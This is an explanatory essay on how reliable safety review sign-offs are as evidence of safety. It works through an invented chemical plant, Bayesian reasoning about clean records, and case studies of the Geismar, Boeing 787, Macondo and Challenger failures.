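# How reliable safety review sign-offs are as evidence of safety in high-hazard organisations and AI developers

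## What a safety sign-off says

A safety sign-off is a recorded decision by a named person or body that a system may proceed, based on its safety review. Organisations that run hazardous technology ask for one before a chemical plant starts up, a rocket launches or a new type of airliner carries passengers. Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, make similar decisions before they release a model. Regulators, crews and people who live nearby rarely see the review itself. They usually have to judge how much confidence the system deserves using only a signature and a short account of the findings.

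The form of a sign-off varies by industry. NASA's managers sign a certificate of flight readiness after a series of reviews. Under its launch policy, NASA also polls every party about five minutes before launch, and each must answer "Go". For US chemical plants, *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*, a standard from the federal workplace-safety regulator OSHA, requires employers to carry out a pre-startup safety review before they let dangerous substances into the equipment. Aircraft manufacturers submit safety assessments to a government authority, which reviews them before it certifies the design. Nuclear operators make many smaller decisions of the same kind through corrective action programmes, which are standing systems for recording and fixing problems. Inspectors from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) assess those programmes under the NRC's *Problem Identification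 and Resolution (PI&R)* (2026).

### A plant with 40 findings

An invented chemical plant is about to restart after a six-week shutdown, during which the owner replaced a feed pump and fitted new valves around several pressure vessels. The federal standard requires a review of changes like these if they are large enough to alter the plant's written safety information. (The Washington State Legislature's *WAC 296-67-339* is stricter and requires employers to carry out a review after all turnaround work, which is work done during a planned maintenance shutdown.) A team of engineers and operators spends ten days on the review and records 40 problems or doubts, called findings. On the morning of the restart, the plant manager signs off with 39 findings marked "closed" and one still open.

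An open item is a finding, or an action arising from one, that the record does not yet show as dealt with. The plant's open item concerns vibration in the new pump, which engineers can measure only when the pump is running at full load. NASA's *Crew Transportation System Certification of Flight Readiness Plan* (2021), which covers astronaut flights on privately built spacecraft, uses the term "standard open work" for work that people know about in advance and cannot finish until a planned later event. Officials sign the certificate with such work still pending. One open item therefore doesn't suggest carelessness, and most readers would call the plant's record clean, meaning that the sign-off has few or no open items.

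Finding 17 was that the high-level alarm on a solvent tank stayed silent when a technician simulated a full tank. A control-room operator noticed this during a test and wrote it down. The team then rated the finding's severity. Safety specialists distinguish a hazard, something that could cause harm, from a risk. HSSIB, which investigates safety in England's health service, defines risk as the likelihood that a hazard will cause harm. An overfilled tank could spill flammable liquid close to a furnace, so the team rated the finding high and ruled that the plant could not restart until someone had fixed it. They assigned it to an instrument engineer and set a due date. OSHA requires similar steps for recommendations from a hazard analysis. Employers must document the actions they intend to take, set a written schedule, and tell the operating and maintenance staff whom the actions affect.

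The engineer at the invented plant traced the silent alarm to a failed relay and replaced it. Because other alarms might use the same kind of relay, the engineer also checked eleven other tanks, found two more bad relays and replaced those too. NRC inspectors look for this kind of evaluation, which covers both the cause of a problem and how far it extends. A supervisor read the work order and the new test result and changed the status of Finding 17 from open to closed. In what follows, "closure" means only that change of status, which can happen without a repair.

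The last stage comes three months later, when a technician simulates a full tank again, unannounced, to see whether the alarm sounds and the operator responds. This is an effectiveness check, a later test of whether a closed item's fix works in practice. The NRC expects nuclear operators to do these checks for actions meant to stop a significant problem from recurring, so most minor findings are not covered. A sign-off on the morning of the restart comes before this check, so the plant manager has the engineer's test of the new relay but not the better evidence of how the alarm performs in service.

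Thirty-six of the 39 closed findings ended as this one did, with a change to equipment, procedures or training. One of the other three ended in a waiver, which is formal permission to proceed although the system does not meet a requirement. A company standard requires a test of the fire-water pump every twelve months. The last test was thirteen months ago, and the chief engineer gave permission to restart and run the test the following week. NASA (2010) uses the word "relief" for waivers and deviations from its safety requirements. NASA's launch policy also limits when waivers can be granted, allowing none for a mandatory launch constraint once the terminal countdown has begun.

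The remaining two findings concerned a control building that stands nearer to the process than current practice would put it. Moving it would take years, so the site director agreed to leave it where it is. This is an accepted risk, meaning a hazard that remains and that someone with authority has agreed to live with. Space agencies and chemical companies alike treat acceptance as a legitimate way to close an item. When an office at NASA cannot meet a condition for flight readiness, it files an exception, which can be closed if the board chair approves accepting the risk. The total "39 closed" therefore combines different outcomes, and someone who reads only the total will probably assume there were 39 repairs.

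### Three claims under one signature

By signing, the plant manager may be asserting that the team carried out the review, that people dealt with what the team found, and that the plant is safe enough to run. Attendance sheets and completed checklists are evidence about whether the review took place, while work orders, test results and signed waivers are evidence about what happened to the findings. No document in the file directly establishes that the plant is safe enough, because that also depends on hazards nobody wrote down.

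The director of NASA's Johnson Space Center makes all three claims in a single statement before a crewed flight. In NASA's prescribed wording, the director has determined that staff followed the required technical processes, that they satisfactorily "dispositioned" departures from requirements (decided each one and recorded the decision), and that readiness for flight is acceptable for the crew. An associate administrator then authorises the crew to fly in light of the remaining risk. The plan's glossary defines safety as the absence of conditions that can cause death, injury or damage. No crewed rocket could meet that definition, so the certificate requires only readiness "within acceptable levels of risk". A sign-off therefore claims that the system is safe enough by a standard that somebody has to set.

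A sign-off is also a claim about a particular use. British defence projects make this explicit with a safety case, a written argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The Ministry of Defence definition, which ASEMS's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024) reproduces, limits the argument to a given application in a given environment. A safety case for the invented plant might cover one solvent at one range of temperatures, and a manager who switched to another solvent could no longer rely on it. The writer of a safety case must also set out the steps from the evidence to the conclusion, so that critics can challenge them.

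A pre-startup review is narrower. OSHA requires reviewers to confirm that construction and equipment match the design specifications; that safety, operating, maintenance and emergency procedures are in place and adequate; that recommendations from the hazard analysis of a new plant have been "resolved or implemented", or that a modified plant has met the rules for managing changes; and that every employee involved in operating the process has completed training. These are sensible checks, but they do not include whether the plant is safe. A reader has to infer that, and the inference holds only if the design was sound and the hazard analysis identified the important hazards.

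The inference fails at the invented plant because one of the valves that the owner fitted during the shutdown sits in the pipe between a pressure vessel and its relief valve. A relief valve opens at a set pressure and lets gas or liquid escape before the vessel can burst. If an operator closes the new valve while heat is still entering the vessel, the relief valve is cut off and the pressure rises until the vessel bursts. The review team compared the new valve with the drawing and saw that the fitters had installed it correctly, but nobody asked whether the drawing was right.

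The manager correctly states that the team carried out the review and that every finding due before restart was closed. The plant is still unsafe because it has a dangerous valve that is not among the 40 findings. Closing those findings more carefully would not have helped, and a more senior manager reading the same file would have had no reason to refuse to sign.

A real accident involved the same arrangement of valves. On 13 June 2013 a reboiler, a heat exchanger that boils liquid for a distillation column, ruptured at the Williams Olefins plant in Geismar, Louisiana. *Williams Geismar Olefins Plant Reboiler Rupture and Fire* (2016), a report by the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB), an independent federal agency, records two deaths and 167 reported injuries. The CSB found that the company had failed to manage or effectively review both the installation of valves that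 could cut the reboiler off from its pressure relief device and the procedures it relied on to keep those valves in the right position. The parallel is imperfect because the CSB's *Status Change Summary* (2017) also lists poorly conducted start-up reviews and poor implementation of actions from hazard analyses, so at Geismar the claims about the review and its findings were themselves weak.

The Boeing 787 battery failures are a closer match to the invented case, because the same mistake passed through several layers of review. Rae and Alexander (2017), in *Probative blindness and false assurance about safety*, reconstruct the sequence from official accident reports. In November 2006 the battery maker, GS Yuasa, drove a steel nail through one cell to force a short circuit. From this single documented test it concluded that a short circuit in one cell would not spread to other cells or cause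 a fire. Thales, which designed the battery subsystem, used that conclusion in its risk assessment. Boeing then used it in its own safety assessment, where it put the likelihood of a cell venting with smoke at less than one in ten billion flight hours. Boeing reviewed its suppliers' analysis and the Federal Aviation Administration reviewed Boeing's, but neither caught the error.

In January 2013, batteries failed on two 787s within ten days, both within the first 52,000 flight hours. If Boeing's figure had been right, the chance of even one such failure in that time would have been about five in a million (52,000 divided by ten billion). Rae and Alexander chose this case and three others because accident reports already described mistaken beliefs about safety. Their work therefore shows that an elaborate review can miss a serious hazard, but not how often that happens.

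### Making a system safer, learning how safe it is, and demonstrating it

One review does several jobs, which is part of the difficulty. Rae and Alexander distinguish three. *Ensurance* is work that directly improves a system's safety, such as adding a second, different means of performing a safety function. *Assessment* improves knowledge about safety. *Assurance* demonstrates safety, often to people who took no part in the other work. At the invented plant, replacing the relay was ensurance, testing the alarm was assessment, and the signed record sent to the owner's head office was assurance.

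The categories overlap. The engineer learned something from the alarm test, and it later served as proof for the supervisor. Rae and Alexander also point out that trying to demonstrate safety can lead to improvements, as when engineers try to prove formally that a design meets its requirements and discover that the requirements are ambiguous. The distinction still explains how people can disagree about whether a review "worked". The team at the invented plant repaired three bad alarms and made dozens of other improvements, which made the plant safer. The review was worth the ten days as ensurance, but it was misleading as assurance because head office came away more confident about a plant with an unprotected pressure vessel.

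A sign-off is mainly a form of assurance, because the signature itself changes nothing in the plant. Its value depends on the assessment behind it and on how much of that assessment reaches the decision-maker. *Flight Certification Approach for NASA's Space Launch System* (Kress, Bordelon and colleagues, 2024) describes the process used before the uncrewed Artemis I mission of November 2022. The rocket's managers set out to affirm that the vehicle was ready and also to communicate the residual risk, which a bare "ready" would have left out. When conditions weakened the controls on a hazard, engineers reassessed the risk and updated it if the baseline had changed.

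According to Rae and Alexander, regulators usually assume that an activity that demonstrates safety would also have revealed any danger. When this assumption fails, the activity makes people more confident than they should be, given what it reveals about real problems. Rae and Alexander call this probative blindness.

### Two readings of a clean record

Suppose a stranger sees only the invented plant's record: 40 findings, 39 closed, one open, and a signature. A skilled team may have searched hard, found most of what was wrong and seen almost all of it fixed, in which case the plant is in good order. Or the team may have walked round quickly and noted what was easy to see, and their colleagues may then have rushed to close the items because the restart date was near.

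An outsider can't tell whether forty findings is a lot, because nobody knows how many a thorough team would have made at this plant. A low count is just as hard to interpret. The NRC warns its inspectors that when one part of a nuclear operator's organisation reports few problems of its own, staff there may be setting too high a threshold for reporting. The inspectors also look for repeated cases in which an operator completed its corrective actions but failed to notice that the problem was still there.

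More informative labels help a little. In June 2017 the CSB gave one of its recommendations from the Geismar investigation the status "Closed – Acceptable Action", so a reader can tell that somebody judged the action as well as logging it. The invented plant's record has only the word "closed", 39 times, and a reader cannot tell from the record alone whether the team was diligent or neglectful.

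## When finding nothing is evidence of safety

A manager at head office who receives the invented plant's record will probably be glad to see the plant restart. The manager is relying on an argument that people seldom write down. If the plant had a serious problem, the review would have found it, and the review left no serious problem unsolved, so the plant probably has none.

Drivers use this kind of argument when they look both ways at a junction, see no car and pull out. On a straight road in daylight the reasoning is good, because they would have seen a car if one had been coming. In thick fog they would see no car whether or not one was coming, so the first premise, that the search would have found the thing if it had been there, is false.

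A review's detection power is the probability that it would record a serious problem if there were one. If detection power were exactly 1, a review that recorded no serious problem would prove there was none, but no real review is that good. Detection power also varies with the kind of problem. The review at the invented plant was strong evidence about workmanship, because the team would almost certainly have noticed a valve of the wrong size. It was almost no evidence about design, because the team had almost no chance of noticing that the drawing put a valve where none should be.

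Even when detection power is high, the probability that a system with a clean record is safe also depends on how likely it was to be safe before the review and how often safe systems get clean records. Thorough reviewers usually leave some issue open even at a good plant. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability given new evidence, combines these two factors with detection power.

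### How far a clean record should raise confidence

The rule is simplest with odds. If a system has a 0.8 probability of being adequately safe, the odds are 4 to 1, because it is four times as likely to be safe as unsafe. Then:

odds of safety after seeing the record = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of a clean record if the system is safe, divided by the probability of a clean record if it is unsafe. A ratio above 1 raises confidence that the system is safe, a ratio of 1 leaves it unchanged, and a ratio below 1 lowers it.

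Suppose that four in five plants of some type are adequately safe when they restart, and that a diligent review gives a clean record with probability 0.6 if the plant is safe and 0.1 if it is unsafe. If we assume for simplicity that a serious problem, once recorded, stays open until someone has fixed it, the review's detection power is 0.9. The likelihood ratio for a clean record is 0.6/0.1 = 6, so a clean record raises the odds that the plant is safe from 4:1 to 24:1, and confidence from 0.8 to 0.96. These inputs are illustrative and were not measured in any industry.

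The same review would leave a reader much less confident in a risky prototype. If the prototype had only a one in ten chance of being safe before the review, the odds of safety would rise from 1:9 to 6:9, and confidence would reach only 0.4. Very high confidence is also hard to get from a review alone. Even a review that gave every safe plant a clean record would raise a reader's confidence from 0.8 to 0.999 only if it missed no more than about one in 250 serious problems.

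Now suppose the reviewers walk round quickly and want to finish. Their review gives a clean record with probability 0.95 if the plant is safe and 0.9 if it is not. The ratio of these probabilities is about 1.06, so confidence that the plant is safe rises only from 0.80 to 0.81. A reader who knew the review was neglectful would ignore the record and come to no harm, but most readers don't know this.

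Anyone interpreting a clean record has to allow for both careful and neglectful reviews, and neglect may be more common where the plant is dangerous. A company that skimps on maintenance may skimp on reviewing too, and a late project can make people hurry both the work and the checks. Suppose that careful reviews find nothing at 60% of safe plants and 10% of unsafe ones, while neglectful reviews find nothing at 95% and 90%. If 10% of safe plants and 50% of unsafe plants get neglectful reviews, a safe plant gets a clean record with probability 0.635 (0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.95) and an unsafe plant with probability 0.5 (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9). The ratio of these probabilities is 1.27, so a clean record raises confidence that the plant is safe only from 0.8 to 0.84. If 80% of unsafe plants get neglectful reviews, the ratio drops to 0.86 and a clean record becomes evidence against safety, lowering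 confidence from 0.8 to 0.77.

| Neglectful reviews among safe plants | Neglectful reviews among unsafe plants | Chance of a clean record if safe | Chance of a clean record if unsafe | Likelihood ratio | Confidence after a clean record (0.80 before) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0.60 | 0.10 | 6.00 | 0.96 |
| 100% | 100% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 1.06 | 0.81 |
| 10% | 50% | 0.635 | 0.50 | 1.27 | 0.84 |
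| 10% | 80% | 0.635 | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.77 |
| 50% | 10% | 0.775 | 0.18 | 4.31 | 0.95 |

A clean record can lower confidence that a plant is safe, even though a clean record from either kind of review, taken separately, favours safety. Out of 1,000 plants in the 80% case, 800 are safe, and 508 of those get clean records. The other 200 are unsafe, and 148 of those get clean records. So 77% of the plants with clean records are safe, compared with 85% of the plants that still have open items. A clean record is partly a sign of neglect (neglectful reviews make up 24% of all reviews but 34% of the clean ones), and in this example unsafe plants are more likely to get neglectful reviews.

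A clean record is evidence against safety whenever an unsafe system is more likely than a safe one to get it. With the two kinds of review above, if 10% of safe plants get a neglectful review, this happens once more than about 67% of unsafe plants get one. It can't happen if neglect is equally common at safe and unsafe plants, however common it is. If a company sends its best reviewers to the plants it worries about most, as in the last row of the table, a clean record is still good evidence of safety, even though many reviews are careless.

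Neglect would have to be heavily concentrated in unsafe plants to reach 67%, so an outright reversal is probably unusual. A more common danger is the 50% case, in which a reader who assumes that every review was diligent will put the chance that the plant is unsafe at 4%, when it is really 16%.

### When everyone agrees

Organisations often respond to doubts about one reviewer by adding more reviewers. Rae and Alexander (2017), in *Forecasts or fortune-telling*, note that safety analysts give combined judgements more weight than a lone expert's, and that this raises people's confidence in the analysis. If the reviewers make their mistakes independently, the extra confidence is justified. Suppose that each of five reviewers would sign off a safe plant with probability 0.9 and an unsafe one with probability 0.3. Each signature has a likelihood ratio of 3, and five independent signatures have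 a combined ratio of 3⁵, or 243, which would raise confidence that the plant is safe from 0.8 to 0.999.

Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, modelled cases in which a hidden fault might affect every observer at once. One example is a police line-up. Using figures from earlier experiments, they assumed that a witness picks out a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one about 13% of the time. They added a 1% chance that the line-up is biased, perhaps because nobody else in it matches the description. In a biased line-up, each witness picks the suspect 90% of the time, guilty or not.

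With even odds of guilt at the start, one identification raises confidence in guilt to 79%, two to 91% and three to 94%. Each further identification lowers it, to 88% after five and 59% after ten. Honest witnesses with poor memories would sometimes disagree, and the chance that ten of them would all pick out even a guilty suspect is about one in 700. A biased line-up is also rare, but it makes ten identifications far more likely, so it becomes the better explanation. Even if only one line-up in ten thousand were biased, confidence would start to fall after five identifications.

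Gunn and colleagues point out that ancient Jewish law had a similar rule. If all 23 judges of a Sanhedrin, a religious court, voted to condemn a defendant, he went free. The Talmud's reason is procedural, since the court had to postpone sentence to the next day in the hope of finding new points for the defence. But the rule also makes statistical sense with plausible error rates.

The five approvers at the plant might share a fault, such as relying on the same wrong drawing, that makes them all sign whether or not the plant is safe. If the chance of this is 5%, the combined likelihood ratio falls from 243 to about 12, and confidence falls from 0.999 to 0.98. The fifth signature adds almost nothing to the first four. However many people sign, the ratio cannot exceed 20, because an unsafe plant always has at least a 5% chance of getting every signature. Gunn and colleagues found the same kind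 of limit in cryptography, where software repeats a test many times to check that a number is prime. More repetitions make the mathematics more certain, but they don't reduce the risk of a memory error that makes the computer pass every number. Over a month, the risk of such an error was more than 2^80 times the failure rate the designers were aiming for.

The line-up is an imperfect model for sign-offs because its witnesses don't confer, whereas engineers usually argue about their doubts in meetings and settle them before anyone signs. Unanimity is then normal for good and bad processes alike, so a long row of signatures isn't suspicious in itself. As signatures are added, confidence tends to level off instead of falling. More signatures still can't raise the limit on the likelihood ratio. If shared faults are more common at unsafe plants, a long row of signatures could even leave a reader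 less confident than before the review.

*The paradoxical nature of easily improvable evidence* (2022) proves a related result that, under some conditions, an additional piece of weak favourable evidence can make a hypothesis less probable. People who become less convinced of a claim after receiving weak evidence for it may therefore sometimes be reasoning soundly, although psychologists who had already noticed this pattern explained it as a mistake. If a company offers a check of its paperwork when it could easily have tested the equipment, a reader has some reason to wonder why it didn't run the test.

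### Reviews that could not have changed anyone's mind

Rae and Alexander use the term "probative blindness" for safety work that creates more confidence than it justifies. It has three criteria: people carried out a specific safety activity at a particular time, they intended or believed that it would provide new information about safety, and the organisation's beliefs about safety did not change as a result. Rae and Alexander use "the organisation's beliefs" to mean those that influence its key decision-makers, who may never have met the people doing the analysis.

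To find examples of probatively blind activities, Rae and Alexander listed the safety activities in the official reports on four accidents and tried to explain each one as some other kind of failure. Some activities never took place, which the reports usually indicated with words such as "should" and "would". In other cases, people's later words or actions showed that the activity had alerted them to the danger, but they couldn't or wouldn't act on it. Some activities were never supposed to reveal anything, and some had no connection with the accident. Rae and Alexander counted an activity as probatively blind only if none of these explanations fitted.

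A good review of a safe plant also leaves managers believing that the plant is safe, so unchanged beliefs alone don't show that a review was blind. Rae and Alexander are more precise when they write of an activity's "inability" to change beliefs. A review should be judged by whether the decision-makers would have changed their minds if the system had been dangerous. If they were equally likely to receive a reassuring answer whether the system was safe or dangerous, the likelihood ratio is 1.

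### The battery scans

One of the four cases is the Boeing 787 battery. Besides the nail test, GS Yuasa put finished cells through a CT scanner, which uses X-rays to show the inside. Inspectors looked for bad welds and stray bits of metal, and the company rejected fewer than 1% of the cells.

After the battery failures of January 2013, investigators from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) visited GS Yuasa's factory. According to the NTSB's *Auxiliary Power Unit Battery Fire* (2014), the factory's scans were too coarse to show individual layers of the coiled electrodes inside a cell. Inspectors could therefore miss small metal particles and wrinkles in the coils, either of which can lead to a short circuit. GS Yuasa said it had not known that its scans might miss metal debris. The investigators judged that weak inspection explained the low rejection rate better than a lack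 of defects did, partly because their own scans and dissections of Boeing 787 cells had revealed wrinkles and the factory had no formal inspection for them.

Thales had hired GS Yuasa and audited its factory in June 2011 and September 2012. All the discrepancies its auditors noted were later resolved. None concerned wrinkles or debris, because Thales did not realise that the manufacturing process could produce them. The audits therefore gave almost no evidence about whether these defects were present. The NTSB never established what caused the short circuit in the battery it examined, so a manufacturing defect remains only a possible cause.

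The sources disagree about how safe Boeing thought the battery was. Rae and Alexander give the predicted failure rate as one in ten billion flight hours. The NTSB, the more direct source, puts the predicted rate of cell venting at about one in ten million flight hours, a thousand times higher. The prediction was badly wrong on either figure. Even at the NTSB's rate, the chance of two such failures in the fleet's first 52,000 flight hours was only about one in 74,000.

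Boeing's prediction was itself based on finding no failures. GS Yuasa had about 14,000 industrial cells of a similar design in service and reported that none had failed. If each cell had run for two years, that record would have been enough, statistically, to support a failure rate of about one in ten million hours for an eight-cell battery. But GS Yuasa's analysis didn't compare how customers used the industrial cells, or in what conditions, with use on an aircraft. Years without a failure on the ground might be very weak evidence about a battery that has to start an aircraft's auxiliary engine.

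The nail test had a different weakness, which was that it may have been run only once. Boeing, Thales and GS Yuasa said there had been other tests, but the NTSB could find records of only one, which GS Yuasa had carried out on a pre-production battery at less than its maximum operating temperature. If a short circuit spread to neighbouring cells three times in ten, a single test would miss the danger seven times in ten. The later reviews all relied on that one result, so their approvals added little independent evidence of safety.

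### The pressure tests at Macondo

On 20 April 2010 the crew of the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon was preparing to leave BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico, which another rig would complete later. Cement at the bottom of the well was supposed to keep oil and gas out. The crew carried out three kinds of pressure test, and the well passed two of them. Investigators for the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling found that neither of those two tests could detect a leak through the bottom cement.

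The remaining test, the negative pressure test, could show whether the cement was sound. The crew lowers the pressure inside the well below the pressure outside and then watches the gauge. If the cement is sound, the pressure stays down. At Macondo it rose to 1,262 pounds per square inch (psi). The crew found a leaking seal higher up, tightened it and released the pressure again, but it rose to 773 psi. They released it once more and it rose to 1,400 psi.

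BP witnesses said a supervisor from Transocean, the rig's operator, attributed the pressure to a "bladder effect", in which heavy mud pressed down on a rubber seal and raised the pressure below it. Transocean disputed their account, and the Transocean men most closely involved died in the explosion. Every industry expert the investigators spoke to said no such effect exists.

BP's site leaders then had the crew repeat the test on the kill line, a narrower pipe that led to the same part of the well. The pressure there stayed at zero for 30 minutes, and they accepted this as a pass, although the gauge on the main pipe still showed 1,400 psi. The investigators thought a thick fluid left over from earlier work might have blocked the kill line. The cement had failed, and the well blew out that night, killing eleven people.

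The negative pressure test itself had excellent detection power, and it revealed the leak repeatedly. But the decision to carry on also depended on how the crew interpreted the test, and the test and interpretation together had very little detection power. Nobody had set criteria for passing or worked out beforehand what pressures to expect. One of the site leaders later admitted that they had not discussed what to do if the test failed.

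Rae and Alexander use "double dipping" to mean repeating an unfavourable test until it gives a favourable result. This makes testing less likely to detect a fault. If a test wrongly passes a leaking well one time in ten, a crew that will accept any pass in three attempts will accept a leaking well 27% of the time. Something similar had already happened with the cement, which laboratory staff tested four times. The first three tests showed the mixture to be unstable, but people blamed the tests, and the fourth was finished only after the cement was in the well.

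The crew did have some reason to doubt the gauge. They expected the cement to be sound, and earlier that day there had been a ceremony on the rig to mark seven years without a lost-time accident. It is reasonable to suspect a test when it contradicts a strong and well-founded belief. But suppose a crew is 95% sure that the cement is sound, and the test gives the right answer 95% of the time whether the cement is good or bad. By Bayes' rule, one bad result should lower their confidence to 50%, which is reason enough to stop and investigate. Nobody on the rig seems to have asked the engineers on shore for help before accepting the result.

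The crew also needed to doubt the reassuring reading on the kill line as readily as the worrying one on the main pipe, since either might have been misleading. Psychologists use the term "motivated scepticism" for examining unwelcome evidence more critically than welcome evidence. Rae and Alexander found signs of it at NASA before the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003.

### Hindsight and the choice of cases

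The warnings at Macondo are easy to see now that we know the cement failed. Readers of accident reports rarely learn about the odd gauge readings that turned out to mean nothing. Rae and Alexander also chose accidents already known for mistaken beliefs about safety, so it is unsurprising that they found such beliefs.

They accept much of this in their paper. They write that beliefs that look unreasonable to investigators were probably rational to people who didn't know what was coming, and in their method they assume that people acted reasonably given what they believed. They put more weight on what people did before an accident than on what people said afterwards, because witnesses tend to adjust their memories to fit the outcome. They chose major disasters because investigators had examined them in depth and the evidence was easy to get. They describe their claims about causes as "cautious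 hypotheses". They also say the conditions they found, such as strong confidence beforehand and no time or money to deal with bad news, are common in organisations that run dangerous systems.

This answer is adequate for showing how probative blindness happens, but not how often. The accident files cover unsafe systems that passed their reviews. To estimate a likelihood ratio, researchers would also need data on the unsafe systems that reviewers caught and the safe systems they examined, which do not produce accident reports. Barton and Rae (2012), which Rae and Alexander cite, estimates that about 20% of accidents involve a hazard that the safety work missed and could reasonably have been expected to identify. This estimate has the same problem, because it gives a share of accidents rather than a failure rate for reviews. Knowing that the conditions are common would help only if they were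 less common in organisations whose reviews work well.

Rae and Alexander propose studying safety work where there has been no accident, and asking how often it leads to a significant change in a design or in operations. A low rate would be hard to interpret on its own, because even an excellent review of a good design may change very little. Researchers would also need an independent measure of how many problems there were to find, for example by planting faults themselves.

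## How an item can be closed while the hazard remains

The calculations so far have assumed that a serious problem, once recorded, stays open until someone fixes it, but people close items for many other reasons. In the earlier example, a clean record from a diligent review raised confidence in a plant from 0.8 to 0.96. Suppose that, one time in five, staff close the items that would have kept the record open and leave the hazards in place. An unsafe plant then gets a clean record with probability 0.28 instead of 0.1 (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2), a safe plant gets one with probability 0.68 instead of 0.6, and a clean record raises confidence only to 0.91. If staff do this half the time, confidence reaches only 0.85. The reviewers search as carefully as before, and unlike probative blindness, this failure begins after they have found the danger.

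### Eight ways to close one finding

Finding 17 at the invented plant was that the alarm on a solvent tank did not sound. An engineer fixed it by replacing a failed relay. The table shows eight ways the same finding could have been marked "closed".

| Route to "closed" | What happened | What a reader who knows the route can conclude | What the reader still can't tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repaired and checked | The engineer replaced the relay, and the alarm sounded in a later unannounced test | The repair worked in practice | Whether the alarm will still work next year |
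| Repaired but unchecked | The engineer replaced the relay and nobody tested the alarm | Somebody did some work | Whether the relay was the fault |
| Repaired in one place only | The engineer repaired and tested this alarm and ignored the other tanks | This tank has a working alarm | Whether other alarms have the same fault |
| Answered with a document or a plan | The manager told operators to watch the level gauge and scheduled new relays for next year | Somebody has thought about the problem | Whether anyone will carry out the plan |
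| Downgraded | The team changed the rating from high to low, so that the restart no longer depended on the alarm | Somebody now considers it less serious | Whether they learned anything new or only needed to restart |
| Merged into another item | A clerk moved it into a project to modernise every alarm on the site | Another item exists | Whether that project's staff know about this tank |
| Waived | The chief engineer allowed 30 days of running without the alarm | The plant fails a requirement, with permission | How dangerous those 30 days will be |
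| Accepted as a risk | The site director agreed to run without the alarm | The hazard remains and somebody has agreed to it | Whether the director understood it, and whether anyone will look again |

In at least five of the eight rows, the alarm is still silent. Some of these closures can be reasonable. Reviewers sometimes rate a problem as more serious than it is, and a later test may show that it is minor. Merging three reports of the same fault saves work if the surviving item keeps the details and the earliest due date. Waivers and accepted risks at least put the remaining hazard in writing, so they are more informative than a repair that nobody checked.

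### A recommendation marked "Complete"

At the Williams Olefins plant in Geismar, a repair made in only one place left a vessel unprotected. In 2001 the company fitted valves that let it run one of two reboilers while keeping the other clean and in reserve. The pre-startup form included a question about whether pressure relief valves were lined up and the valves leading to them sealed open. Managers approved the form with that question unanswered.

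In 2006 a hazard-analysis team noticed that excess pressure could build up in the reboilers. According to the CSB, the team recommended that the company "consider" locking open at least one valve on each reboiler, so that the relief valve on top of the distillation column could protect both. In January 2010 the company's tracking system listed the recommendation as "Complete". Workers had sealed open a valve on the reboiler in use, but the reserve reboiler's valves stayed shut, and it had no relief valve of its own.

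The recommendation itself contributed to the problem. The contractor who led the hazard analysis wrongly believed that both reboilers ran at the same time. Sealing an idle vessel open to the process would have been unusual, which the CSB thinks is probably why staff sealed only the working one open. The wording can't have helped either, since a recommendation to consider something is technically complete once someone has considered it.

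The next hazard analysis, in 2011, relied on the tracking system. Its team listed seals on both reboilers as existing safeguards without sending anyone to look, and asked for the engineering drawing to show them. In May 2012 the engineering records coordinator saw that the plant's list of seals required one only on the reboiler in service. The coordinator added a note to the drawing to match the list, which made the drawing accurate but left the reserve reboiler unprotected.

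Liquid propane had meanwhile collected in that reboiler without anyone knowing. On 13 June 2013, a supervisor investigating a drop in water flow probably opened the valves and let hot water into it. The reboiler burst about three minutes later. The CSB advises companies to verify an action in the field before marking it closed. It also notes that a relief valve on each reboiler would have been a better safeguard than seals and harder to install wrongly. A field check in 2010 would have taken far less time than the two later paperwork reviews. Those reviews could have found the missing seal only if someone had questioned the first entry.

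### Challenger's O-rings

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch, killing its crew of seven. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (1986), known as the Rogers Commission, traced the accident to a joint in the right-hand booster rocket. Two rubber O-rings, a primary and a secondary, sealed each "field joint" between segments of the booster's casing, and another pair sealed the joint between the casing and the nozzle. The contractor, Morton Thiokol, had designed the joints to keep hot gas away from the rings.

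At NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, a memo of 15 September 1980 made any open problem with parts in the most critical categories, including these, a "launch constraint". The constraint stayed in place until engineers had established a way to stop the problem recurring, or had good reason, such as a different design, to conclude that it would not occur on the flight in question.

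In December 1982 Marshall reclassified the joint because pressure inside the motor could bend it enough to disable the secondary ring. The new classification meant that the joint had no reliable backup and that its failure could destroy the shuttle. NASA required backups for such parts, so a senior official at headquarters signed a waiver in March 1983, a week before the next flight. Several managers later testified that they still expected the secondary ring to work in most cases.

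When a flight in February 1984 came back with damage to a field joint, Marshall opened a problem report. Engineers calculated that gas could erode at most 0.090 inches of a ring, and a laboratory test had shown that a ring could still seal with 0.095 inches missing. According to an entry that March, erosion might occur on future flights but was "not a constraint to future launches". That is hard to reconcile with the 1980 memo, which made an exception for problems that would not recur but not for problems that engineers thought tolerable.

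In June 1985 engineers took apart a nozzle joint from a flight in April. The primary ring had eroded by 0.171 inches, nearly twice the calculated maximum, and had never sealed. Gas had also eroded the secondary ring. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, imposed a launch constraint, recorded in the problem system on 10 July. It covered the nozzle joint but not the field joints, one of which later failed. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the commission, asked why the constraint excluded field joints. Mulloy said that erosion of a secondary ring was a new and more serious event, and that until then the primary ring had always sealed. Ride suggested that if the analysis was wrong for one joint, it should have been suspect for the other. Mulloy replied that field joints already had a stronger leak test.

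Mulloy then waived the constraint for each of the next six flights, on the grounds that nozzle joints would now get the stronger test too. Engineers thought that putty in the joint had hidden a faulty primary ring from a test at 100 pounds per square inch, so they raised the pressure to 200. The higher pressure gave more certainty that the primary ring could seal, but it also blew holes in the putty through which hot gas could reach the rings. The commission found that after the change, 88% of flights had nozzle-ring damage or leakage. Mulloy's definition of a constraint was also weaker than the memo's. Mulloy testified that a constraint required managers to present the problem at the flight readiness review and show that it was within their experience.

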